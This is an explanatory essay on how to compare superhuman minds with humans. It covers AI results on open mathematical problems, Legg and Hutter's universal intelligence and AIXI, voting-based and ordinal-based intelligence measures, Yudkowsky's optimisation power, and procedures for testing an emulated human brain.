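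A low score on such a test is hard to interpret because some of the problems may be impossible for any mind to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection is a similar set of 50 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. *OEIS Open* reports that between 10 and 40% of them may have no solution.

High scores can also mislead if nobody counts the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. An OpenAI release of October 2026 partly addressed this complaint. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372. About 63% of these results, some 230, were full solutions, which is about 6% of the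 problems posed. Another 27% settled special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

The most famous problem to be solved is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at certain well-understood points and at points whose real part is one half. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

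A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several separately written programs had checked the logic.

This is stronger evidence than most because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that earlier successes might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis meets the requirement that an examiner choose the tasks before seeing the results, though it is only one task.

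The proof covers only one task. It shows that the human race's earlier record does not dominate what a mathematician and an AI can do together, because they did something the race had not, but it can't show that they dominate the race. A list of unsolved problems contains only tasks on which people have scored zero, so no machine can do worse than people on it. To show general superiority, a machine would also have to match people at things they already do well, such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

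Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) makes the narrower claim that AI systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. The 2026 results support the narrower claim well, but they are weaker evidence about hospitals and treaties, where no program can check the answer and the outcome may take years to appear.

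A person and a machine beat the record together, drawing on the mathematics published since Riemann. Alpöge came up with the plan to extend an idea that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude did much of the technical work that followed, over about six weeks. We can't tell from the proof alone how either would have done without the other.

The human race could also have done more than its record shows. If 100 mathematicians at a time had worked full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, they would have put in about 17,000 years between them. The group of 30,000 that Genewein and colleagues imagine would put in nearly 18 times as much. No mathematical problem has ever had that much work, and such a group might have found a proof. When Alpöge's proof appeared, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had a 940-page attempt, though he said it was far from ready.

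### Why the bar moves

An open problem works as a test of this kind only once. After a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis, any mathematician can use the result, and a later machine that proves it again will only match the record. As djbinder puts it, mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proven. Each win by a machine therefore adds to what the human race can do in the next comparison.

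Ordinary progress also raises the bar, but slowly. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, mentions that the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year, despite people's efforts to organise it better. At 2% a year, productivity would rise 37% between 2010 and 2026. AI tools can lift people much faster on particular tasks. Since his student days, Alpöge had expected to take on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, but with Claude he finished it in weeks.

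If people may use any tool they like, no machine available to them can ever beat them. Somebody can always hand the task to the machine, so

s(people + machine) ≥ s(machine)

on every task, provided the people don't get in the way. The best the machine can do is tie, which is the human obsolescence test again. For a machine to win outright, the rules have to deny people that machine and anything like it.

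A fixed date such as 2010 does this, but it also gives every later mind a head start. Today one biologist can use a public database to look up the shape that the AI system AlphaFold predicted for almost any known protein. Thousands of experts with the tools of 2010 could have determined only a small fraction of those shapes in ten years. By this measure the biologist outperforms an entire research field, though she may be no cleverer than its members.

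It would be fairer to give both sides the same books and databases and bar only the human side from using AI. But somebody would then have to decide whether that ban covers search engines, translation software, the programs that checked the Riemann proof, and databases that an AI system filled in. A cutoff date is cruder, but everybody can agree on what it excludes.

An emulated expert has a person's memories and character, so it might reasonably claim to be a member of the human race. If emulations count as members, the race's best individual is always at least as good as any emulation, so no emulation could be smarter than humanity, however fast it ran. The comparison therefore makes sense only if the human side is limited to biological people.

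## Measures defined without reference to humans

An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, and any score for the human race depends on who counts as a member and which tools the members may use. Several researchers have tried to define measures without reference to humans, so that the same measure would apply to a person, a chess program and a mind nobody has built yet.

### Universal intelligence

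The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that description into a formula piece by piece.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is any task or world that gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. It then sees the coins and gets a reward if it was right. Nobody has to explain the rules, because an able agent can work them out from the rewards, as an animal does when a trainer feeds it for doing a trick. This helps when the candidates may not share a language.

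An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin game pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5, while an agent that guesses at random is right a third of the time, so its V is about 0.33.

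How quickly rewards lose value over time affects which agents do well. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon earns 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. If rewards count equally in every round, the explorer trails 90 to 36 after 100 rounds and takes the lead only after round 640. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the explorer never catches up.

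There are infinitely many environments, so an examiner can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a program that prints the results of a trillion coin tosses would almost certainly have to list nearly all of them. The weight is 2^−K, so each extra bit halves it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

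These weights, like IQ tests, favour agents that try simple explanations first. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum of its weighted values over every environment μ that a computer could produce:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

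Legg and Hutter check the formula against some simple agents. One that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and the program is useless in the others. A basic learner that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that also remembers the previous turn scores higher, since it can master a game that rewards the player only for switching actions, and one that plans two turns ahead scores higher still. They say it is usually hard to prove which of two more complicated agents has the higher score. They don't settle how a person would score, but they think it possible that people would score no higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

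### The agent at the top of the scale

AIXI, an imaginary agent, has the highest possible score. The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI. The agent starts by treating every computable environment as a possible explanation of its situation and gives each one the weight 2^−K. After each observation, it raises the weight of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the rest. It then calculates how much total future reward to expect from each possible action, averaged across all the environments it hasn't ruled out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

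AIXI has the best weighted average score across environments, but it does not win in every one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would be far safer, although it would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows more generally that an agent gets the maximum score exactly when it acts as well as possible under the examiner's own weights. So AIXI comes top partly because it weights environments exactly as the exam does.

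The car example also affects how one should compare AIXI with a trained mind. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with another learning method. To compare it with a finished AI model, one should first give AIXI the same training data. The same must apply to comparisons with an emulated expert, who brings decades of memories to the test.

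Nobody can calculate either the score or AIXI's actions exactly. To confirm an environment's K, one would have to check that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can identify which ones. Finding a short program therefore shows only that K is no larger than that program's length. Calculating AIXI's actions requires K for every environment, as well as a search through every possible future. Programs can approximate AIXI, but simple versions need enormous computing power for small improvements.

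### How the programming language changes the score

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists call this choice of language the reference machine, and it determines every weight in the formula.

| Environment | V for agent A | V for agent B | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
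| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

In language 1, A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60 and B scores 0.51. In language 2, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.66. The ranking reverses even though the agents are the same and no program's length changes by more than two bits.

The choice of language can greatly change the weights, even though a well-known theorem limits its effect on K. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other with the help of a translator, so switching languages changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But the weight is 2^−K, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

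*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the score can depend on the choice of language. For any agent that a computer could run, however stupid, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the player does exactly what that agent would do, and gives no reward after the first departure. In some language this environment has a very short program and carries most of the weight. An agent that believed those weights would copy the stupid agent for as long as it expected any worthwhile reward, so it would never find out whether departing really ended the rewards. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a suitable language, any computable agent can score close to the maximum and AIXI close to the minimum, and they call the score "entirely subjective".

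Hutter, one of the critics, helped to invent the measure. The problem arises because an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never try the action that would correct it. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the next item whatever it guessed, and a bad choice of language leads it to make only a limited number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. A Novel Superintelligence would therefore not dominate a squirrel, or a program that does nothing, if the list of tasks included every computable environment.

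The languages in these proofs are contrived, and nobody would use one for a real exam. In one of them, every program is at least as long as the agent's lifetime, counted in turns. An examiner could reasonably judge one mind more intelligent than another if it scored far higher in a dozen ordinary languages. But the measure can't settle a close contest, and it includes no rule for deciding which languages are ordinary. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from environments that people find interesting. That may well give a better test, but the definition would then depend on human interests.

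### Turns and seconds

An agent's universal intelligence is the same whether it takes a second or a century to choose each action, because the environment does not change until the agent acts. The theory defines an agent as a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and rewards. Fast Emulation follows the same rule as the expert whose brain it copies, so the two have the same universal intelligence.

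Million Copies scores hardly any better. Tested one at a time, the copies all score the same as the expert. If they confer and choose a single action, they can divide up the thinking, but with no time limit the expert could do much of it alone, one part after another. The human race can't be scored until somebody decides how eight billion people would choose a single action, and Giant Computer can't be scored until somebody writes its software. Novel Superintelligence is the only test case that this measure might place clearly above the expert, and it could be far ahead of all the others.

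An examiner can give speed some credit by limiting the time for each turn. With one minute per turn, Fast Emulation has nearly 17 hours of subjective time to consider each move. This would help it a lot in a difficult puzzle but not in the coin game, where nobody can beat 0.5 if the coins are fair.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a timed test that begins with very simple environments and allows only a short time in each. The next environment is more complex if the candidate does well and simpler if it does badly, and the time allowed grows as the test goes on. The environments are balanced so that random actions earn nothing on average. The examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Fast Emulation would beat the original expert on such a test if its screen and controls could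 keep up with it, because it could try a thousand times as many actions in the same ten minutes.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, argues instead that a test should count the interactions a candidate needs to learn and ignore physical time. If two machines solve a problem by trying every possibility, the one that finishes first because its hardware is faster hasn't shown more intelligence. By that standard Fast Emulation and the expert tie again. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

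### Two attempts to build a test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided having to calculate K by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time, and using each program as an environment. Long programs come up less often than short ones, by about the factor the formula requires, so an agent's average reward over a large sample is an estimate of its universal intelligence.

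Their programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols, in which any string of symbols is valid. They added a ninth symbol for random events. Each program had 1,000 computing steps per turn, and about 90% of programs finished in time. Every program ran twice, once with its rewards reversed, so a random agent scores zero. Most agents faced 10,000 programs, in runs of up to 100,000 turns.

In the longest runs, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest. A program that tracks only the average reward of each action scored higher, and three versions of Q-learning scored higher still. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a working approximation of AIXI, came first, and it scored higher when it had more computation for planning. In shorter runs MC-AIXI was no longer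 first because it learns slowly, but the other agents stayed in the same order.

Legg and Veness tried several changes to the language, such as a larger set of symbols or a different order of outputs, and got much the same results. This is somewhat reassuring after Leike and Hutter's proofs, but the changes were small variations on one language, and the agents were all simple programs whose ranking was never much in doubt. No people took the test, though Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found many of the programs with 30 symbols quite incomprehensible.

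The zero on this scale is also a choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes another natural choice, with weights that give a random agent a score of 1/2. The scores therefore can't show that one agent is, say, twice as intelligent as another.

Insa Cabrera's thesis reports a test taken by 20 students, researchers and professors from a university department. Each player moved between coloured cells on a screen, in seven environments that had three to nine cells and lasted 350 turns in total. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved around the same cells in a repeating pattern. Players received a reward for sharing a cell with Good and a penalty for sharing one with Evil. They knew only that they should collect as many rewards as possible. A Q-learning program played the same environments separately.

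| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (possible range −1 to 1, random play scores 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between score and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The program did slightly better than the people, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.506). The figures are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program.

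Q-learning is a very simple method, and Insa Cabrera assumes that people are much more intelligent. He therefore concludes that the test fails to measure different kinds of mind on one scale. Some of the reasons are particular to this experiment. Most players said they didn't understand what was going on until about halfway through, and the colours of the cells distracted them. The researcher had picked the program's settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each. The program's scores also fell more steeply than people's as the environments became more complex, so a harder test might have favoured the people, though he doubts that they would have coped well with longer patterns.

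He thinks the bigger problem is the weighting. A test that selects environments mostly for their simplicity will almost never include one that contains other minds, or one in which earlier learning helps with later problems, and people are good at handling both. Legg and Veness make a similar point about the results, suspecting that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If they are right, the same bias would affect an emulation, which has a person's strengths and weaknesses. To score well, the emulated expert would need environments that a universal test hardly ever contains.

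Insa Cabrera judged the test by whether it ranked people above a simple program. This check is sensible, since a thermometer that shows ice as hotter than steam is broken, but it means the measure is not really independent of people. Researchers who accept a test only when it agrees with what they already believe about humans and simple programs will have more trouble when it ranks two minds about which nobody has a clear opinion.

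### An election among environments

Universal intelligence adds up rewards, so one huge win can outweigh many small losses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) instead compares two agents by giving each environment one vote, which goes to the agent that earns more reward there. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 doesn't change the task. In the example with three environments, B would win by two votes to one, even with the weights that gave A the higher score.

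Simple majority voting can go round in circles, however. Suppose three agents earn rewards in this order:

| Environment | Most reward | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3. Each agent beats one rival in two of the three environments and loses to the other in two of the three, so there is no most intelligent agent.

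Alexander avoids this by changing the election rule to specify in advance which sets of environments can win. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain in everyday terms the conditions these sets must meet. An agent with no votes loses, extra votes never hurt, and if one set of voters can't win, then all the remaining voters together can. The last condition, which is much less obvious, is that if two sets of voters can each win, the voters who belong to both sets must be able to win alone. Mathematicians call a collection of winning sets that meets these conditions an ultrafilter.

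The last condition prevents a cycle. If environments 1 and 3 can win together, and so can 1 and 2, then environment 1 can win alone. Environment 1 is then a dictator, and the ranking is the order in the first row of the table. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that there is always a dictator when the number of voters is finite. A dictator is no use here, because a test with one environment is too easy to fake. For any agent, there is another that ignores everything it sees and earns the same reward by repeating the first agent's moves.

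Mathematicians can prove that voting rules without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many environments, but also that nobody can write one down. Alexander's election therefore never produces a cycle, but nobody can actually hold it. It is useful because he can prove general facts about the outcome, which he and Pedersen found too difficult with Legg and Hutter's formula.

One of these facts is about teams that look at their first observation in each environment and then hand the whole job to one member. Alexander proves that a team of two like this always ties with one of its members, and the same reasoning covers any finite team. If the human race worked this way, with a chess champion for chess, a translator for translation and so on, it would rank no higher than one of those specialists. Most people would say the team was better than any of them, and it often would be if rewards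 were added up. Alexander admits that he has no results for richer kinds of teamwork, such as designing an airliner.

Fast Emulation again ties with the expert, because they take the same actions and earn the same rewards. Novel Superintelligence would beat the expert under some ultrafilters and might lose under others. Alexander also warns that his comparison suits machines better than people, because it assumes that an agent stays the same from one environment to the next, whereas people change as they learn.

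### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from what an agent achieves. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by the agent's own preferences. Then find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the agent brought about. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is

bits = −log₂(fraction)

An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, one in the best 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, and one in the best millionth scores about 20 bits.

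Unlike the other measures, this one can order several of the test cases with simple arithmetic, at least for an easy kind of task. Suppose the goal is to find a good design for a radio aerial, and that an expert can judge one randomly chosen design an hour just by thinking about it. The best of n random designs usually falls in about the top 1/n, which is worth log₂ n bits. In a 40-hour week the results would be roughly these:

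| Who is searching | Designs judged | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 40 | 5.3 |
| Fast Emulation | 40,000 | 15.3 |
| Million Copies | 40 million | 25.3 |
| Everyone alive, if all were experts | 320 billion | 38.2 |

Searching a thousand times as many designs adds only 10 bits. This ranking is for blind search, which can be divided perfectly among any number of workers. A mind that understood aerials well enough could get 40 bits from the first design it considered, which is how Novel Superintelligence might beat all the others. Giant Computer could evaluate an astronomical number of designs, but only if somebody gave it a program for evaluating aerials.

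The number of bits depends on what counts as a possible outcome. If the list also included 999 useless lumps of metal for every aerial, every score would rise by about 10 bits. Fast Emulation would still lead the expert by 10 bits, but the ratio of their scores would fall from nearly 3 to about 1.7 (25.3 bits against 15.3). Optimisation power is therefore measured on an interval scale, like Celsius, so ratios between scores are not meaningful. Differences also mean little unless both minds face the same list of outcomes.

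The measure also depends on what an agent wants. A superintelligence that only cares whether a lamp is on gets 1 bit for switching it on, if the lamp would be on in half of the possible outcomes. A lottery winner gets more than 20 bits through luck. An examiner can deal with luck by repeating the test, but must also give both minds the same goal before comparing them. Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as efficient optimisation, which also accounts for the time and resources an agent uses. Fast Emulation needs about a thousand brains' worth of computing to gain its 10 bits, so its advantage depends on whether the examiner limits time or hardware.

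### Numbers beyond infinity

Alexander's other measure depends only on what an agent knows, not on its actions. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) imagines a mind alone in an empty room with eternity to think, and scores it by the largest ordinals it can describe. Ordinals extend the ordinary counting numbers beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes right after all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next is ω + 1, and the series never ends.

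Alexander represents each ordinal with a computer program that prints other programs. A program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

| Program | Its number |
|---|---|
| Stop at once and print nothing | 0 |
| Print the program for 0, then stop | 1 |
| Print the program for 1, then stop | 2 |
| Print the programs for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever | ω |
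| Print the program for ω, then stop | ω + 1 |
| Print the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on for ever | ω·2 |
| Print the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on for ever | ω² |

An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it knows a correct program. An agent could write programs for ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on one at a time, but to reach ω·2 it has to notice the pattern and write a loop that covers them all. To reach ω², it has to notice the pattern in such loops and write another loop that covers those. Alexander conjectures that each step of this kind takes more intelligence than the ones before.

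Alexander says that agent A totally endorses agent B if A has the code that generates everything B knows and also knows that B never believes anything false. His main result is a proof that A must then rank higher than B. A can write a program that prints every program B knows to be correct. Since A knows that B is never wrong, A knows that this new program is correct too, and its number is greater than any of B's. So no agent can totally endorse itself. An endless chain of agents that each totally endorse the next is also impossible, because ordinals can't decrease forever.

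Alexander uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer would normally know its creation's code and would want the creation to believe only true mathematics. A designer that knew it had succeeded would totally endorse its creation, and so would rank above it.

The theorem is sound, but the argument works only if the designer knows that its creation is never wrong. Developers of AI systems have the code but can't vouch for everything the system will say, and the same would be true of engineers who scanned a brain they didn't understand. Alexander says only that an explosion isn't inevitable, and he describes a way around the theorem. Two designers could each write half of the code and keep it secret from the other, so neither could vouch for the result.

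The ranking also has little to do with general ability. A mathematician who had a machine's code and a guarantee that it was never wrong would outrank it on this scale, even if the machine was better at every practical task. Every agent has unlimited time, so speed makes no difference and Fast Emulation ties with the expert. Million Copies also ties with the expert, because its members all start with the same knowledge and have the same time to think. A Novel Superintelligence that knew larger ordinals than any person would rank above every individual, though a human race that pooled its knowledge might still match it.

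Ordinals can represent a gap that no finite number of equal steps will close. If agents rank at 1, 2, 3 and so on, each is a full step better than the last, but none reaches ω. Vinge's claim about the dog's thousand years was about this kind of gap. Ordinary scores can't represent it, because enough equal steps on a scale of ordinary numbers will close any gap.

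## Testing an emulated human mind

An emulated expert can take the same tests psychologists give people, so an examiner can compare its scores with the original expert's. The examiner should check that the copy is accurate, then test it at high speed, and record every change made to it.

### Checking the copy against the original

The first test should run at ordinary human speed, so that any difference in scores comes from the copying and not from the speed. The emulation doesn't have to match the expert's score exactly, because people's own scores vary from one sitting to the next. If the scores from two sittings correlate at r, the gap between one person's two IQ scores has a standard deviation of

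15 × √(2(1 − r))

A good IQ test has a reliability (r) of about 0.95, so the difference between a person's scores on two sittings has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Leaving practice aside, about 95% of people would score within about nine points of their first result when retested. If the expert scored 145, an emulation that scored 140 would pass and one that scored 125 would fail.

The expert has to take the test before the scan, because mapping a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain, at least with the methods that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. A good emulation will therefore remember the test. People who retake an ability test gain about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, or about four IQ points, so the emulation should do slightly better than the expert did. An examiner can avoid this by testing the emulation on a second set of questions that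 the expert never saw.

A matching total score is still weak evidence of a good copy. If scores follow a bell curve, about 11 million living people would score 145 or more, and an emulation of any of them might pass. The examiner should also compare the scores on each part of the test and ask about things few people other than the expert would know, such as the details of an unpublished proof.

Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for a brain emulation. The first two are scans and databases, which don't run. The table below lists the others, with the question each one bears on.

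| Level | What the emulation must do | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional | Produce a good range of basic brain activity, such as a waking state or deep sleep | Whether the model works as a brain at all |
| 4. Species generic | Show the full human range of behaviour and learning | Human intelligence |
| 5. Individual | Resemble this brain more than any other, with most of its memories and skills | This expert's intelligence |
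| 6a. Social role | Do all the tasks of some human job and, ideally, pass for the original among people who knew them | Practical ability, and identity as others see it |
| 6b. Mind | Have the same kind of conscious experience | Consciousness |
| 6c. Personal identity | Be a continuation of the original person | Identity |

Levels 4 and 5 matter most for ranking minds. An emulation at level 4 can think and learn like a human being, but not necessarily like the expert, so its scores could be well above or below the expert's. Level 5 adds the expert's abilities and training. Levels 6b and 6c don't affect any score, because they concern whether the emulation is conscious and whether the expert has survived.

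Researchers don't yet know how much biological detail each level requires. Most people at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop expected a human emulation to need at least a model of every neuron's firing, and some thought that capturing an individual would also require the electrical state of each cell's membrane. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building one model in the greatest possible detail, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. An intelligence test could help detect that point, although damage to personality might appear before the score drops.

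### Speeded tests and power tests

A speeded test has too many easy questions to finish in the time allowed. In one common example, people have two minutes to copy symbols that stand for digits. Almost everybody would get a perfect score with enough time, so the score measures how fast they work. A power test has harder and harder questions and a generous time limit, or none, so the score depends on which questions a person can answer at all. A vocabulary test is close to a pure power test. Many reasoning tests are a mixture, because the puzzles get harder and time is short.

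Among people, speed and intelligence are somewhat correlated. In 2001, Ian Deary and colleagues reported on 900 Scottish adults who had taken a reasoning test and pressed buttons as quickly as they could. When people had to choose among four buttons, reaction time correlated with the test score at −0.49, meaning that faster people tended to score higher, and it accounted for about 24% of the differences in scores. With a single button, the correlation was −0.31, and reaction time accounted for about 10% of the differences.

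The study doesn't justify extending that relationship to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Nobody had their brain sped up, and the faster people may have had brains that worked better in several ways at once. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse suggested in 1996 that slow processing harms thinking in two ways. A slow thinker may run out of time, or may forget the result of an early step before finishing a later one. Running an emulation faster helps only with the first problem, because its forgetting speeds up too. If the expert forgets an unrehearsed phone number after 20 seconds, Fast Emulation forgets it after 20 milliseconds, having had the same number of thoughts.

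Experiments that give people extra time are more relevant. In 2004, Brent Bridgeman and colleagues removed questions from sections of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, giving students up to about 50% more time per question. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and mathematics scores by less than 30. High scorers tended to gain more, while students scoring 400 or below gained nothing. Fast Emulation would have far more than 50% extra time, so these results can't show where its score would level off. They suggest that lack of time is only a minor obstacle on such questions, and that more able people benefit more from extra time.

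### Forty minutes on two clocks

Suppose the test has 36 reasoning puzzles and a 40-minute limit. The examiner should give it to Fast Emulation twice, with different puzzles, and time one sitting in subjective minutes and the other in clock minutes.

Forty subjective minutes take 2.4 seconds on the examiner's clock. The emulation does as much thinking as the expert did, so it should get the same score, within the variation expected when someone retakes the test. If it passed the earlier check at normal speed and now scores much lower, the likely cause is something in the faster setup, such as a simulated screen that updates too slowly.

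In 40 minutes of clock time, the emulation has 40,000 subjective minutes, or about 28 days. Even if it works only eight hours a day, it has more than 300 times the usual time limit. Suppose the expert reached puzzle 30 in her 40 minutes and got 27 right. With plenty of time, she might also correct two careless mistakes and solve three of the last six puzzles, for a total of 32. The emulation could do this within a few subjective hours, which is well under a minute for the examiner. The remaining four puzzles depend on ideas that may never occur to her, and another three weeks might produce one of them or none.

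The effect of clock time on other kinds of question varies widely.

| Task, with the usual time limit on the outside clock | Gain for Fast Emulation |
|---|---|
| Copying symbols | Very large, up to the maximum score |
| Reasoning puzzles | Moderate, until only puzzles beyond its ability remain |
| Mental arithmetic | Moderate, mostly from checking answers |
| Vocabulary and general knowledge | Almost none, unless it has books |
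| Repeating a list of digits | None, if it hears them at its own speed |
| Learning a new subject from a textbook | Very large |

The first row shows why the examiner shouldn't average these results into a single IQ. Someone who copies 80 symbols in two minutes would need less than three and a half minutes to fill a page of 135. Fast Emulation fills that page in a fifth of a second, well within the two-minute limit. Its perfect score would raise its average, but only because it runs fast, which the examiner already knew.

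The last row is the most important for comparing the emulation with other minds. An expert can learn a lot from a month with a textbook, but this hardly helps on a puzzle test, and how much it helps on a real project is a separate question. An examiner should publish both the subjective score, which shows how well the emulation thinks, and the clock score, which shows what it can deliver by a deadline.

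### Keeping a record of changes

A weak superintelligence should do no better than the original expert when both have the same subjective time. If it beats the expert by more than retesting can explain, something other than its speed has improved, and identifying what improved would require a record of changes.

Suppose engineers enlarge the emulation's short-term memory so that it can hold 14 digits instead of seven. It thinks no faster, but it can follow arguments that the expert would lose track of, which is a step towards strong superintelligence. Giving the emulation a calculator matters less, because the examiner can let the expert use one too. If the emulation uses an AI system that can solve the puzzles by itself, a high score shows little about the emulation.

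To separate these effects, the examiner can start from one saved copy and test four versions of it with equal subjective time. Here are some invented scores out of 36:

| | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| As copied | 27 | 29 |
| Edited | 31 | 36 |

The tools alone add two points and the edit alone adds four, but together they add nine. The extra three points may arise because the tools produce more information than an ordinary memory can hold.

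Engineers could also improve a mind without understanding what they were doing. They might make small random changes to thousands of copies, keep the one with the best score, and repeat. After enough rounds, a mind that began as human could become a strong superintelligence.

The record should include the emulation's subjective age and what it has studied. A mind that has spent 300 subjective years on mathematics is very different from the expert whose brain the engineers scanned. It has probably gained mostly crystallised intelligence, and only by having more time, so it still seems right to call it a weak superintelligence. But no person has ever lived that long, so nobody can check whether the expert would have done as well in the same time.

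### How the test can go wrong

If engineers copy one of the Million Copies after it takes a test, every new copy remembers the questions. The examiner should therefore save the emulation before its first test and start each sitting from that saved state.

Used carefully, the same trick allows better measurement than is possible with people. One score on a test with an r of 0.95 is typically off by about 3.4 points. If 100 fresh copies each took a different but equivalent version, the error in their average would be only about 0.3 points. The expert's own score would still be uncertain, since she took the test only once or twice. Using the highest score instead of the average would be misleading, because with errors of that size, the highest of a million scores would be about 16 points too high through luck alone.

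An unfamiliar body can lower an emulation's score. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that new emulations may need time and effort to learn to use their simulated bodies. Until they do, a test of drawing or arranging blocks would partly measure clumsiness. The examiner could wait until simple movements stop improving, or use questions that can be answered yes or no.

Slow input is a bigger problem for Fast Emulation. A screen that shows 60 pictures a second would change once every 17 subjective seconds. If a human examiner took five seconds to read out a question, the emulation would listen for 83 minutes. Digits read aloud at one per second would arrive nearly 17 minutes apart, which would make a short memory test a different task. The whole test, including the room and the examiner's voice, must run as fast as the mind.

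Sandberg and Bostrom think existing video-game technology could provide a simulated environment good enough for testing, but they warn that a person would probably find it confining or unstimulating. This hardly matters for a single sitting, but Fast Emulation could spend 28 days there during the examiner's lunch break. A poor score at the end might reflect boredom or distress.

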